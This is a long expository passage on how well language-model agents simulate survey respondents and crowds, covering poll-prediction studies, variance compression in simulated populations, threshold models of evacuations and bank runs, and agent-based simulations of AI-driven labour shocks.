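Bang and colleagues tested sixteen language models on 250 questions from polls in nine countries, all conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after the models had been trained. The models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents on these questions, compared with 6 to 23 on 961 older ones. So they did no worse on answers they could not have read, which counts against the view that their skill is mostly memory. But the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. On three older surveys, one covering Africa, one Latin America and one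 many countries, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

Some answers were much worse than these averages. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error on the older surveys. Asking a second language model does little to identify those questions, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all sixteen models was worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone.

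Verasight used language-model agents to forecast 14 competitive US Senate races ahead of the November 2026 election. It drew 1,000 agents per state from a simulated electorate that it had matched to the 2024 results and to national figures on party support. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then gave a probability for each agent's vote. The company froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

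| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error in the winning margin (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The error is measured on the margin between the two candidates, so a miss of 8.3 points means each candidate's share was off by about 4 points. The root-mean-square error also counts large misses more heavily than small ones. Removing each method's average lean reduces the typical error to about 6 points for the agents and 5 for the polls. Much of the agents' disadvantage therefore comes from leaning the same way across all the races, perhaps because Verasight had matched the agents to the previous election.

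This is some evidence that polls are better, but the agents predicted only one fewer winner correctly, and the 14 races aren't independent tests because they were all part of one national election. I put more weight on the size of the error than on the ranking.

 

The Pew Research Center ran a broader comparison between digital twins and its own surveys. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults.

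Pew and Verasight both survey real people, so both have an interest in this result, while companies that sell simulated respondents have the opposite interest. Two days before Pew's report came out, Deane (2026) stated the centre's policy in *How Pew Research Center is*: "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." Verasight sells interviews, which gives its researchers a reason to doubt a cheap substitute, but Morris and colleagues published their prompts and tried to build the strongest system they could. Bang and colleagues, who work at universities in Switzerland and South Korea, also concluded that language models cannot safely replace fieldwork on high-stakes questions.

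### Familiar questions, new questions and actions

Morris and colleagues asked their 1,000 agents 16 questions, using GPT-5.4, and compared the answers with those of real people. The average error was 6.6 points for each answer option, but it varied sevenfold between questions:

| Question | Average error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of President Trump's performance? | 2.1 |
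| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of tax money? | 4.6 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| Should the government deport all undocumented immigrants? | 9.2 |
| How should Congress balance tax cuts and social spending? | 11.0 |
| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

The agents did about as well as a real poll of 1,000 people on the two much-polled questions at the top. They did worst on the strike in Venezuela, which took place after GPT-5.4's training. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 cut the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the extra agents repeated the same mistakes.

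Morris and colleagues think the agents do well when party loyalty largely determines the answer. This fits the table better than novelty alone, because people have argued about deportation for years, yet the error there was twice as large as for the operation in Iran. That is a problem for crisis planning, since party loyalty is probably a poor predictor of whether a family with no car will walk to a border.

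The company's other tests gave similar results. Its agents missed by an average of 14.5 points on 52 questions about subjects such as health care, education and technology. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* gives an average error of 19.8 points on consumer behaviour, where the agents greatly overstated how much coffee people drink.

Bafna and colleagues found a similar weakness in a study that ruled out leakage of the answers. On 8 July 2026, before a yearly survey of the Baltimore area went out, they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions that were new that year. They had built one agent for each of the 1,271 people in the previous year's survey, using that person's profile and answers to 258 questions. The agents ranked the new questions by average answer in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect order and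 0 is no relation. Two simple statistical methods using the previous year's answers scored about 0.2.

The agents did well on these new questions, although most were about ordinary life in a familiar city. Their errors were largest on three questions. They walked much more often than real residents, 64% of them had opened a window in the past day compared with 37.5% of residents, and their answers about where they would like to be living in three years were far from those of residents. The last of these questions is the closest to one about displacement.

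Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, provide a broader comparison of opinions and choices. They combined 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, and tested 45 language models. Each model had to predict how a group of people divided among the possible answers. The score is:

S = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even guess)

The error is the share of people who would have to switch answers for the prediction to match. It is half the ARD when the totals agree. Suppose people split 70, 20 and 10 across three answers, and the model predicts 50, 30 and 20. Then 20% would have to switch, compared with 37% for an even guess of a third each, so the score is about 45. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average error of an even guess over the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero on questions with an even split.

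The best model on SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero, which is worse than guessing that people choose every answer equally often. These models are now well behind the best available, so the overall scores probably understate what current agents can do. The differences between tasks are more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on a set of US opinion questions but only 5.5 on choices between risky gambles. On dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, it scored −38 in one dataset and 71 in another version. Fleeing a town is also a risky choice, but the gambles in SimBench involved no actual danger.

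### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

An aid agency may want to know whether families with small children leave earlier than single men. The two polling organisations disagree about whether simulated people exaggerate or understate differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of Pew's report, finds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Morris and colleagues found that their agents pulled Democrats and Republicans towards an even split, with an average error of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. In the Senate test, Verasight's agents again got the direction of most group differences right but made them too small.

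The way researchers collect answers might explain much of this. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a gap of 20 points. If each agent gives only its most likely answer, the whole first group may say yes and the whole second group no, and the gap becomes 100 points. If each agent gives cautious probabilities, such as 55% and 45%, the gap shrinks to 10 points. The Verasight studies that found compressed differences used probabilities. The company's first experiment asked for one answer per agent, and the agents exaggerated both sides on a question about housing and almost never said "don't know". Pew's result would make sense if its twins also gave single answers.

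The profiles may also matter, because Morris and colleagues predicted each agent's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. That can produce too many unusual combinations, such as Republicans with very liberal views, which would pull the simulated parties towards each other. Pew's main finding is also about demographic groups, while the worst compression in the June study was between parties. Morris and colleagues did not see the same pull towards an even split among Black voters, young people or graduates.

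No one has tested any of these explanations by running both designs on the same questions, so a planner cannot yet tell whether a simulated gap between families and single men is too wide or too narrow. Hu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they asked about a specific group instead of the whole population, and it fell most for groups defined by religious practice. They deliberately chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop is probably smaller on typical questions.

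### Reasons for optimism

Anthis and colleagues (2025) argue that the obstacles to simulating people with language models are tractable. In their abstract, they list better prompts, fine-tuning and complementary methods as promising directions. They think the method is already good enough for exploratory research, such as pilot experiments, and that wider use may soon be possible as language models improve. The Baltimore study supports using it for exploratory research, since a rough ranking is enough for deciding which questions to include in a survey.

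Larger language models score higher on SimBench, and in Bang and colleagues' study the strongest recent models were as informative as several times more human respondents than the small open ones. Fine-tuning helped the Baltimore agents predict which questions would divide people most, although their answers still varied less than real people's.

Training models on human behaviour may be more promising than training them on opinions. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model trained on behavioural data. The researchers compared its simulated populations with the human results of 15 social science studies that they had kept out of its training. Chiron's error in predicting the distribution of answers was 0.0755, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for three leading general models.

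The same test covered the effects of experiments, such as how much a message changes people's behaviour, which is close to what a planner needs when comparing two policies. The general models badly misjudged the size of these effects and did worse than a much smaller model with no special training. Chiron's estimates were more cautious and closer to the human results. Chiron's underlying language model may have been trained on text about a study even when that study was kept out of Chiron's own training, but the general models could have benefited from the same leakage.

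Real answers from the people in question improve a model's predictions most. In Bang and colleagues' weekly US polls, the best language model alone was as informative as 31 respondents. When it was given the real results for half of the survey, that rose to about 50 on the other half. For a subgroup, such as young voters, the model was as informative as 27 respondents from that group, or 163 once it had the result for the whole population. An aid agency could similarly give a model interviews with the first few hundred people to cross a border. But the method has been tested only on polls in this study, and the agency would have to buy its first tents before it had any interviews.

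## How errors in individual agents become errors about crowds

If people decide independently, an error in each simulated person produces an error of the same size in the total. For example, if each agent is 5 percentage points too likely to leave, the forecast departure rate will be 5 points too high. But in a crisis people watch one another, so a small error about individuals can either disappear in the total or change the forecast from almost no one leaving to almost everyone leaving.

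### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. He called that number the person's threshold. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

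If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

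An even spread of thresholds from 0 to 99 is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 25. He varied its standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around the mean. As the standard deviation rises from zero, the number of rioters grows slowly to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. The average threshold is the same throughout, but a wider spread means more people have thresholds near zero and start the riot, and more have slightly higher thresholds and keep it going.

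The calculation is short. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The crowd stops growing when F(r) equals r.

Granovetter lists migration among the uses of his model. Suppose a city has 100,000 households, and each leaves once it sees a certain share of the others leave. The average threshold is 25%. The formula gives these outcomes:

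| Standard deviation of thresholds (percentage points) | Households that eventually leave |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | about 300 |
| 12 | about 4,000 |
| 13 | nearly all |
| 15 | nearly all |

If the real standard deviation of the thresholds is 15, 4,800 households leave on the first day, and the total reaches 8,900, 14,100, 23,400, 45,800 and 91,800 on the following days. A simulation with the right average threshold but a standard deviation of 9 forecasts 300 departures and no crisis. A modeller who checked only the average would miss the error.

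The same arithmetic applies to a bank that keeps enough cash to pay out 10% of its deposits and whose depositors withdraw when they see enough others doing so. If their thresholds have a standard deviation of 12, about 4% withdraw and the bank survives, but at 13 everyone tries to withdraw and it fails. A run on shops works in a similar way, except that emptying shelves give people a further reason to stockpile, so thresholds probably fall as the run goes on.

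Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In 37% of them, nobody has a threshold of 0 and nothing happens. In another 14%, one person riots but nobody has a threshold of 1. The same city can therefore have a large riot one week and nothing the next, without any change in what people want. Giving friends more influence than strangers also changed the outcome. The crowd in which everyone had rioted then usually ended with a single rioter.

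Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that the sensitivity to chance largely disappears if people are slightly erratic. They simulated crowds of 100 with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's critical case, which has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached almost full participation and the rest stalled. When people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time, all the crowds reached full participation within 25 steps. Crowds of 1,000 needed 10 steps, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

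Chance differences in who is present matter less when planning for a whole city, but a larger population does not correct a wrong spread of thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko also found that erratic people can start a cascade in a group with too few natural instigators, and that their errors never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. A simulation whose agents behave too predictably will therefore tend to miss crises.

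### Evidence that people influence one another

There is evidence that evacuees behave roughly as Granovetter supposed, though his paper contains no data. *A Method for Formulizing Disaster Evacuation Demand Curves Based on SI Model* cites findings that people are more likely to evacuate once most of their friends and relatives have decided to go, even if they first meant to stay. Many people in low-risk areas leave alongside those in danger, which researchers call shadow evacuation.

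Laboratory groups tip as well. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments on social conventions by Centola and colleagues, and experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, who could predict where a group would tip from measurable features of its members. The second result is encouraging because it suggests that researchers can measure something like a threshold, but agreeing on a convention in a laboratory is very different from abandoning a home.

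*Collective Decision Dynamics in Group Evacuation* (2016) reports that, in an evacuation experiment with human players, individual decisions did not generally predict strategy in a group. Silicon sampling usually asks each agent separately, which may not be enough to predict how a group would act.

Rule-based models can include such influence, though few do so through existing relationships. The review *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations* (2023) found only four models, or 5.7%, that do. In one of them, households leave once a certain percentage of the households in their network have decided to go. *Effects of Property Recovery Incentives and Social Interaction on Self-Evacuation Decisions* (Krisnanda, Chiong and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,000 households that copy better-off neighbours. The evacuation rate rose considerably when the best-connected households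 were persuaded first, and could fall when the least connected were. The rate also jumped at certain levels of priority. Each result is an average over five runs, so it would not show whether some runs ended with everybody gone and others with most people at home.

### Simulated people differ too little

Language-model agents tend to differ from one another less than real people do, a pattern called variance compression. In one guessing game, for example, each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. GPT-4's guesses clustered at 33, 50 and 66, as human guesses do, but it rarely chose the numbers in between, which many people pick.

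*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 simulation studies that were highly cited or came from leading AI conferences. Fourteen compared their results with human data of some kind, and all fourteen checked the average. Only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found it lower than in humans. Of the other two, one did not compare its variance directly with real data. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that depend heavily on how people differ, such as a population's tipping point, but only four of these checked both the average and the variance.

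Twenty-one prominent papers are a small and unrepresentative sample, but other work also suggests that simulated people vary less than real ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) divides the standard deviation of simulated answers to each question by that of human answers, so 1 means an equal spread. The median ratio was 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three datasets, and 0.99 in the American National Election Studies, though that last figure is based on only four questions. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which digital twins varied less than the people they copied on 154 of 164 outcomes.

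These ratios are close to the 0.6 in the city example, where the simulated standard deviation was 9 and the real one was 15. But they describe survey answers and laboratory choices. None of these studies measured how many neighbours a family would need to see leaving before it left too, so the size of the compression when families actually flee is unknown.

Wu and colleagues trace the problem to training, which rewards a language model for producing the most likely text and so favours common views over rare ones. Changing the persona, the language model or the temperature (a setting for how randomly it picks words) did not reliably remove the problem. Further training to follow instructions may add to it. Hu and colleagues found that this training improves predictions on questions where most people agree and worsens them where people are divided. People are likely to be divided over whether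 to leave home before the shelling starts, so the training may worsen predictions of that choice.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested compression in agents that interact. It used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people, each linked to a few neighbours, chose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing.

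The researchers tested nine language models, which cooperated at very different levels, and continued with the one closest to the human average. On a regular grid, its agents cooperated in 29% of rounds, against 37% for people. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had in the human experiment. But individual agents varied less than people did, with a standard deviation of 0.069 against 0.170. On an uneven network the gap was much smaller, at 0.148 against 0.158. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' choices. Because the researchers chose the model for its average, the similar average is weak evidence that the agents behaved like people.

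### A simulated bank run

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, come closer to a real crisis. They simulated Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, two American banks that failed in 2023, and a third, regional bank. Each had 50 depositors. In every round, GPT-4.1-mini received a description of each depositor's situation and of neighbours' posts, and chose whether that depositor would withdraw or stay.

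A setting called the spillover rate controls how strongly bad news about Silicon Valley Bank alarms First Republic's customers. First Republic survived in most runs when the rate was below about 0.10 and failed in most when it was higher. At the researchers' baseline of 0.30, the bank failed in 85% of runs.

In a comparison with a laboratory experiment on bank runs, the language model's choices moved in the right direction as the bank became riskier, but they were "smoother than human data", with fewer of the odd decisions that people make. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the match worse.

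Replacing the language model with a simple formula left the tipping point in about the same place. This is some reassurance that GPT-4.1-mini's quirks did not create the result, but it also means that the network and the rules for the banks largely determined it. The simulated banks failed in the same order as the real ones did in 2023, but the researchers had scripted parts of the first two banks' decline and reduced the spillover to the regional bank by 80%. The location of the tipping point therefore depends heavily on assumptions that this match does not test.

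### Which way other biases push a forecast

Compression usually makes a simulated population too calm, because it removes the people who would go first. Other biases can push the other way.

Language models often exaggerate how much a person's group determines their views, although Pew and Verasight disagree about the direction of this error. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60 to 69% of the variation among simulated people. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. In a simulated bank run, supporters of one party might all withdraw their money at once while the rest left theirs in.

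Stereotyping can ruin a forecast even if the overall spread is right. Suppose the simulated city has four equal groups, and everyone in a group has the same threshold: 5%, 20%, 30% or 45%. The mean is 25% and the standard deviation is 14.6, almost the same as in the real city. But nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody leaves. If shelling forces out 5% of households, all the others follow within three days. Stereotyped agents move in blocks, which can make the forecast either far too low or far too high.

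Language models also have less data to draw on for poor countries. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which models reproduced most differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural differences. Surveys rarely reach people while they are fleeing, so there is even less data to check agents' behavior against at that stage. If an agent relies on assumptions from rich countries, it may have savings, a car and trust in official warnings that the family it represents lacks. The simulation would then overstate how early and how far people travel, and understate how many are stuck.

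Agents can be too cautious. *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026) gave 600 agents different personalities and sent them a series of evacuation alerts. All the conscientious agents evacuated, as did all those with no assigned personality. Planners who relied on agents like these would prepare too little for people who refuse to leave. But in a bank run, caution can mean withdrawing early, so the same bias would exaggerate the run.

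The evidence on cooperation is contradictory. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated far more than people do, another in which models never cooperated again after a betrayal, and a third in which most models used up a shared resource. A simulation would understate hoarding if its agents were too cooperative and overstate it if they were too greedy. A planner would need to test the language model it uses in a similar situation to know which error to expect.

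Agents may also be too well informed. Rajan and Ruaño's simulated depositors see the bank's true condition in every round, whereas real depositors often act on rumours, so the simulation probably understates runs on sound banks. Giving agents only what a real person would know partly fixes this, but a language model may still have background knowledge that the person lacks.

On the other hand, Wu and colleagues cite a simulation of about a million social media users in which agents followed the crowd more readily than people do. In the city, this would lower the average threshold. If the agents' thresholds have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points but average 15% instead of 25%, nearly every household leaves, as in the real city. The forecast is then right because two errors cancelled, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel in the next city.

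Finally, the outcome can depend on a few words. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) placed 1,000 agents in a network and asked each whether to share a political post, given how many of its contacts had shared it. On one network, between 5.9% and 20.6% of agents had to start sharing a post for it to reach half the population, depending on the post. For most numbers of contacts, agents needed more social pressure to share "Migration must be stopped" than "Migration must be limited". People might also react differently to these posts, but the study has no human data for comparison.

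The number of contacts mattered as well. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, it shared with a probability between 20 and 94%. A single percentage threshold therefore does not describe these agents. By measuring how single agents responded at each number of contacts, Baumann and Starnini could predict the whole network's behaviour, including where it tipped. They used a small open model, Mistral 7B, and agents without memory or personas, so richer agents would need more measurements. Still, a modeller could use this method to measure agents' thresholds before simulating a city.

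### Repairs

One repair is to draw each agent's choice at random from the probabilities the language model writes in its answer. Hu and colleagues found that for models trained to follow instructions, these written probabilities match human answers much better than the probabilities the model assigns internally to each option. Random draws also restore a few agents who act unexpectedly, and Macy and Evtushenko's results suggest that such people matter.

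Drawing agents' decisions at random can confuse randomness with lasting differences between people. Suppose every agent has a 5% chance of leaving, and the modeller draws again each day. After ten days, about 40% have left even if nobody influenced anybody. If instead 5% of agents are ready to leave and the rest are determined to stay, the total stays at 5%. Both versions give the same forecast for the first day. The modeller can avoid this confusion by drawing each agent's threshold for leaving once and keeping it, but then needs to know how thresholds are distributed.

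Mixing several language models may not make simulated agents much more varied. Wu and colleagues report that groups of different models still concentrate on a few strategies. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared answers to 1,310 questionnaire items and found 61% less variance when the prompt asked models to simulate humans than when it was neutral. Models may therefore become more alike when they simulate people, which is when a modeller wants them to vary.

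Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of their agents with ones that chose at random. The correlation with the human pattern over time rose from 0.62 to 0.74 on the uneven network, but fell when the network changed every round. The remaining agents still responded to their neighbours in the wrong way.

Modellers can also correct the output afterwards by reweighting, which counts some agents more than others until the totals match a human survey. Reweighting cannot supply a kind of person who is missing. In one dataset, *Item-Mean Surrogates* found 28 outcomes on which every simulated person gave the same answer, so no set of weights could change those results.

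Stretching the simulated answers to the right spread is more promising if the pattern of differences between them is right. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) finds that a language model largely preserves which groups vary more, though less precisely at finer levels of detail. The modeller still needs to know how far to stretch. For the simulated city with a standard deviation of 9, the ratios of 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 imply a real standard deviation between 14 and 18, at which nearly everyone leaves. The ratio of 0.99 implies about 9, at which only about 300 households leave. A small survey of the people concerned would help more here than a better language model.

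With such a survey, the language model may not be necessary. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial people with realistic spreads and correlations, did as well as the best language-model respondents. It also cites several studies in which simulated people failed to reproduce the correlations between real people's attitudes. These correlations matter for simulating who flees, because the most frightened families may also be the ones without a car.

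No one has yet shown that any of these repairs makes a simulated crowd tip the way a human crowd does. A more cautious design uses language models only for roles with few actors, and written rules for the mass of people. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a simulation of the market for AI systems, where language models play companies, funders and a regulator, while 51 groups of consumers follow fixed rules. In a refugee simulation, a language model could play the ministry that decides whether to close a border, and the families could have explicit thresholds. Those thresholds would still be guesses, but the modeller could change their standard deviation from 12 to 13 and see that the forecast depends on it.

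## Simulating a labour shock caused by AI

A labour shock caused by AI would probably take years, whereas a bank run can be over in days. Employers would make many of the decisions that matter, so a simulated population of workers covers only part of the shock. Forecasts also differ widely. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) contrasts two from 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that it would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Although these forecasts measure different outcomes, a government could hardly prepare for both with the same plan.

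To estimate how AI's abilities affect the unemployment rate, a simulation has to model, in turn, which tasks AI can do, which firms adopt it, which jobs shrink, where the displaced workers go, and how spending responds. Modellers have good data for some of these steps and have to guess at others.

### From capability to unemployment

Researchers usually measure AI's abilities by exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. They split each occupation into tasks, often using O*NET, a US database of jobs, and ask experts or a language model which tasks AI could help with. Others count how often people ask a chatbot for help with each task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by one such measure, 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4% in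 low-income countries. The review cautions that these measures show only whether automation is feasible and leave out the costs, laws and social factors that decide whether and when it happens.

Employment can rise or fall at the same AI exposure score. In an invented example, a country has a million office workers, and AI could do half of their work. If firms employing 20% of them adopt AI and halve their labour, the country needs 900,000 office workers to produce the same output. If lower prices then increase orders by 25%, it needs 1,125,000. If firms employing 80% of them adopt AI and orders stay the same, it needs only 600,000.

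The best data on chatbot adoption come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained people, the figures were 93% and 28%. Adoption therefore depends heavily on managers' decisions, and a modeller has to make assumptions about those decisions over the next five years. In *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) write that nobody has a method for predicting how individual employees will respond over time, and they propose simulating a firm's own staff with language-model agents.

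Adoption doesn't determine which jobs shrink, either. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. But the 2025 review reports that on online freelancing platforms, demand for skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50%. Customers can stop hiring a freelance translator at once, while an employer has to reorganise the office before it can cut jobs. The modeller must also assume how much more people buy when prices fall. In the example, that assumption accounts for the difference between 900,000 and 1,125,000 workers.

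To simulate where displaced workers go, modellers have detailed records of which occupations people moved between in the past. But they have to assume that workers will make similar moves in a shock that may close several of the usual routes at once.

Spending is the hardest step to simulate. Suppose 100,000 people lose jobs that paid $40,000 a year and benefits replace half of their income. If they each cut their spending by the $20,000 they no longer receive, shops and firms lose $2 billion in sales. If every $100,000 of sales supports one job, another 20,000 people lose theirs, then 4,000 more, and so on to a total of about 25,000 further job losses. But employers also save $4 billion in wages. If they, their shareholders or their customers spend half of that in the same places, those further losses don't happen. A modeller who leaves spending out in effect assumes that the two effects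 cancel.

Lee (2026), in *Position*, lists six obstacles to predicting AI's effect on work:

- Researchers have poor data on AI's abilities and use, and imperfect data even on employment.
- AI's abilities change while researchers are studying them.
- Firms may not use AI for everything it can do.
- Cause runs both ways, because a shortage of workers can itself lead a firm to buy AI.
- Workers in the same occupation differ, so an average for the occupation can mislead.
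- Outcomes take years to appear, and statisticians keep revising the figures.

Two of the three simulations described next include automation, but neither captures this two-way causation. Both impose automation from outside the model, so a shortage of simulated workers cannot speed up adoption, and a glut of cheap ones cannot slow it down.

### A network of occupations

*Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) focuses on how workers move between occupations. Its model links 464 occupations by the probability that an American who left one between 2010 and 2017 moved to another. Each simulated worker is employed or unemployed, and belongs to the occupation of their most recent job.

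The modellers give each occupation a target number of jobs, which changes as automation spreads. Its current number of jobs is its workers plus its vacancies. In every time step, each worker has a small basic chance of losing their job, the same in all occupations. If the occupation has more jobs than its target, the worker faces an extra chance:

extra chance = γ × (current jobs − target jobs) / workers employed

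The setting γ controls how fast employers adjust. If an occupation has 960 workers and 40 vacancies, and its target drops to 900, it has 100 jobs too many. With γ at 0.2, each worker's extra chance of losing their job is 0.2 × 100 / 960, or about 2.1%. If the basic chance is 1.5%, about 34 people lose their jobs in that step. Vacancies open at a basic rate in every occupation, and faster in those below target.

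Each unemployed worker then applies for one job. The chance of applying to an occupation is proportional to its number of vacancies times the historical probability of moving there. Suppose 60% of typists who changed jobs in the past stayed typists, 30% became receptionists and 10% became care workers. If there are now 10 vacancies for typists, 40 for receptionists and 100 for care workers, the weights are 6, 12 and 10. An unemployed typist therefore has a 21% chance of applying to be a typist, 43% to be a receptionist and 36% to be a care worker. Each vacancy goes to a random applicant, or stays open if it has none. Workers affect one another only by competing for vacancies, so with many workers the researchers can replace the agents with equations for average outcomes, much as Huang and Unwin did for refugees.

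Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues base the size of the shock on two older sets of scores. Frey and Osborne asked experts whether 70 occupations could be automated within two decades, then used machine learning to extend the answers to 702. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock scored how suitable occupations were for machine learning. Del Rio-Chanona's team acknowledges that these scores are not forecasts of job losses, but for simplicity treats each one as the share of an occupation's jobs that automation removes. They spread the change over 30 years, with most of it in about 10. They also keep the total number of jobs constant by assuming that people work shorter hours and share the remaining work.

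With Frey and Osborne's scores, unemployment rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% and then falls. With the other scores it hardly changes, because they affect most occupations about equally, and equal losses cancel out when the total number of jobs is fixed. By the same logic, an AI that could do half of the work in every occupation would cause no unemployment in this model. The model measures the mismatch between workers and vacancies, so a planner shouldn't read its 6.7% as a forecast of unemployment from AI.

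The simulation is more informative about which workers would struggle to find new jobs. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both had a score of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rose by 21% among dispatchers and fell by 17% among pharmacy aides, who could move more easily into growing occupations. Childcare workers had a low score but still did worse, because displaced workers from other occupations competed for their jobs. If workers could move freely between all occupations, unemployment would start lower, at 4.1%, and rise only to 4.7%.

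Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested the model on the Beveridge curve, the relationship between unemployment and vacancies. When vacancies are plentiful, unemployment is usually low, and after a recession the curve tends to loop back along a higher path. They fitted the rates of losing jobs and opening vacancies, and the size of a simulated business cycle, to US data from 2008 to 2018, and the model reproduced the loop. But they calibrated it on a single cycle, and they mention the risk of overfitting. A second calibration method changed the exact numbers but not the overall pattern. Neither method tests the response to automation or the results for individual occupations. The researchers suggest calibrating against what happened to each occupation in earlier recessions, which would better test the results planners need. The model also ignores wages and assumes that workers can move anywhere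 in the country.

*Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) calibrates a model with the same number of occupations by estimating a range of plausible settings and how they depend on one another. It then applies an automation shock, but takes the automation probabilities from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, so the more careful estimation doesn't make the shock any more certain.

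Such a model cannot produce new occupations, because researchers fix the list at the start and workers can move only to occupations on it. Adding a "new job" category would not help much, because researchers would need to estimate how many vacancies it will have and how often typists or dispatchers will move into it, and there are no past moves to count. The 2025 review found no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations. In the Danish survey, 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Those tasks may stay inside existing jobs or become new occupations. If displaced workers can enter those occupations, the model overstates unemployment, but if they lack the necessary skills, the added vacancies will not help them.

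### Asking about groups instead of individuals

The network model's workers follow the same rule whatever their circumstances. A language model could take account of age, income or government payments, but asking it about millions of people every week would be expensive. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reduce the cost in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models* by asking about types of people, which they call archetypes. They simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

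Their prompt describes a person's sex, age, area and monthly income, the number of new cases nearby, how long the pandemic has lasted, and any stimulus payment. It then asks for a yes or no on whether the person chooses to work and whether they isolate at home. The researchers put each question to GPT-3.5 three times for each archetype and used the share of yes answers as a probability. Each simulated New Yorker then decides at random with the probability for their archetype. About 400 queries are enough for one weekly decision by the whole city.

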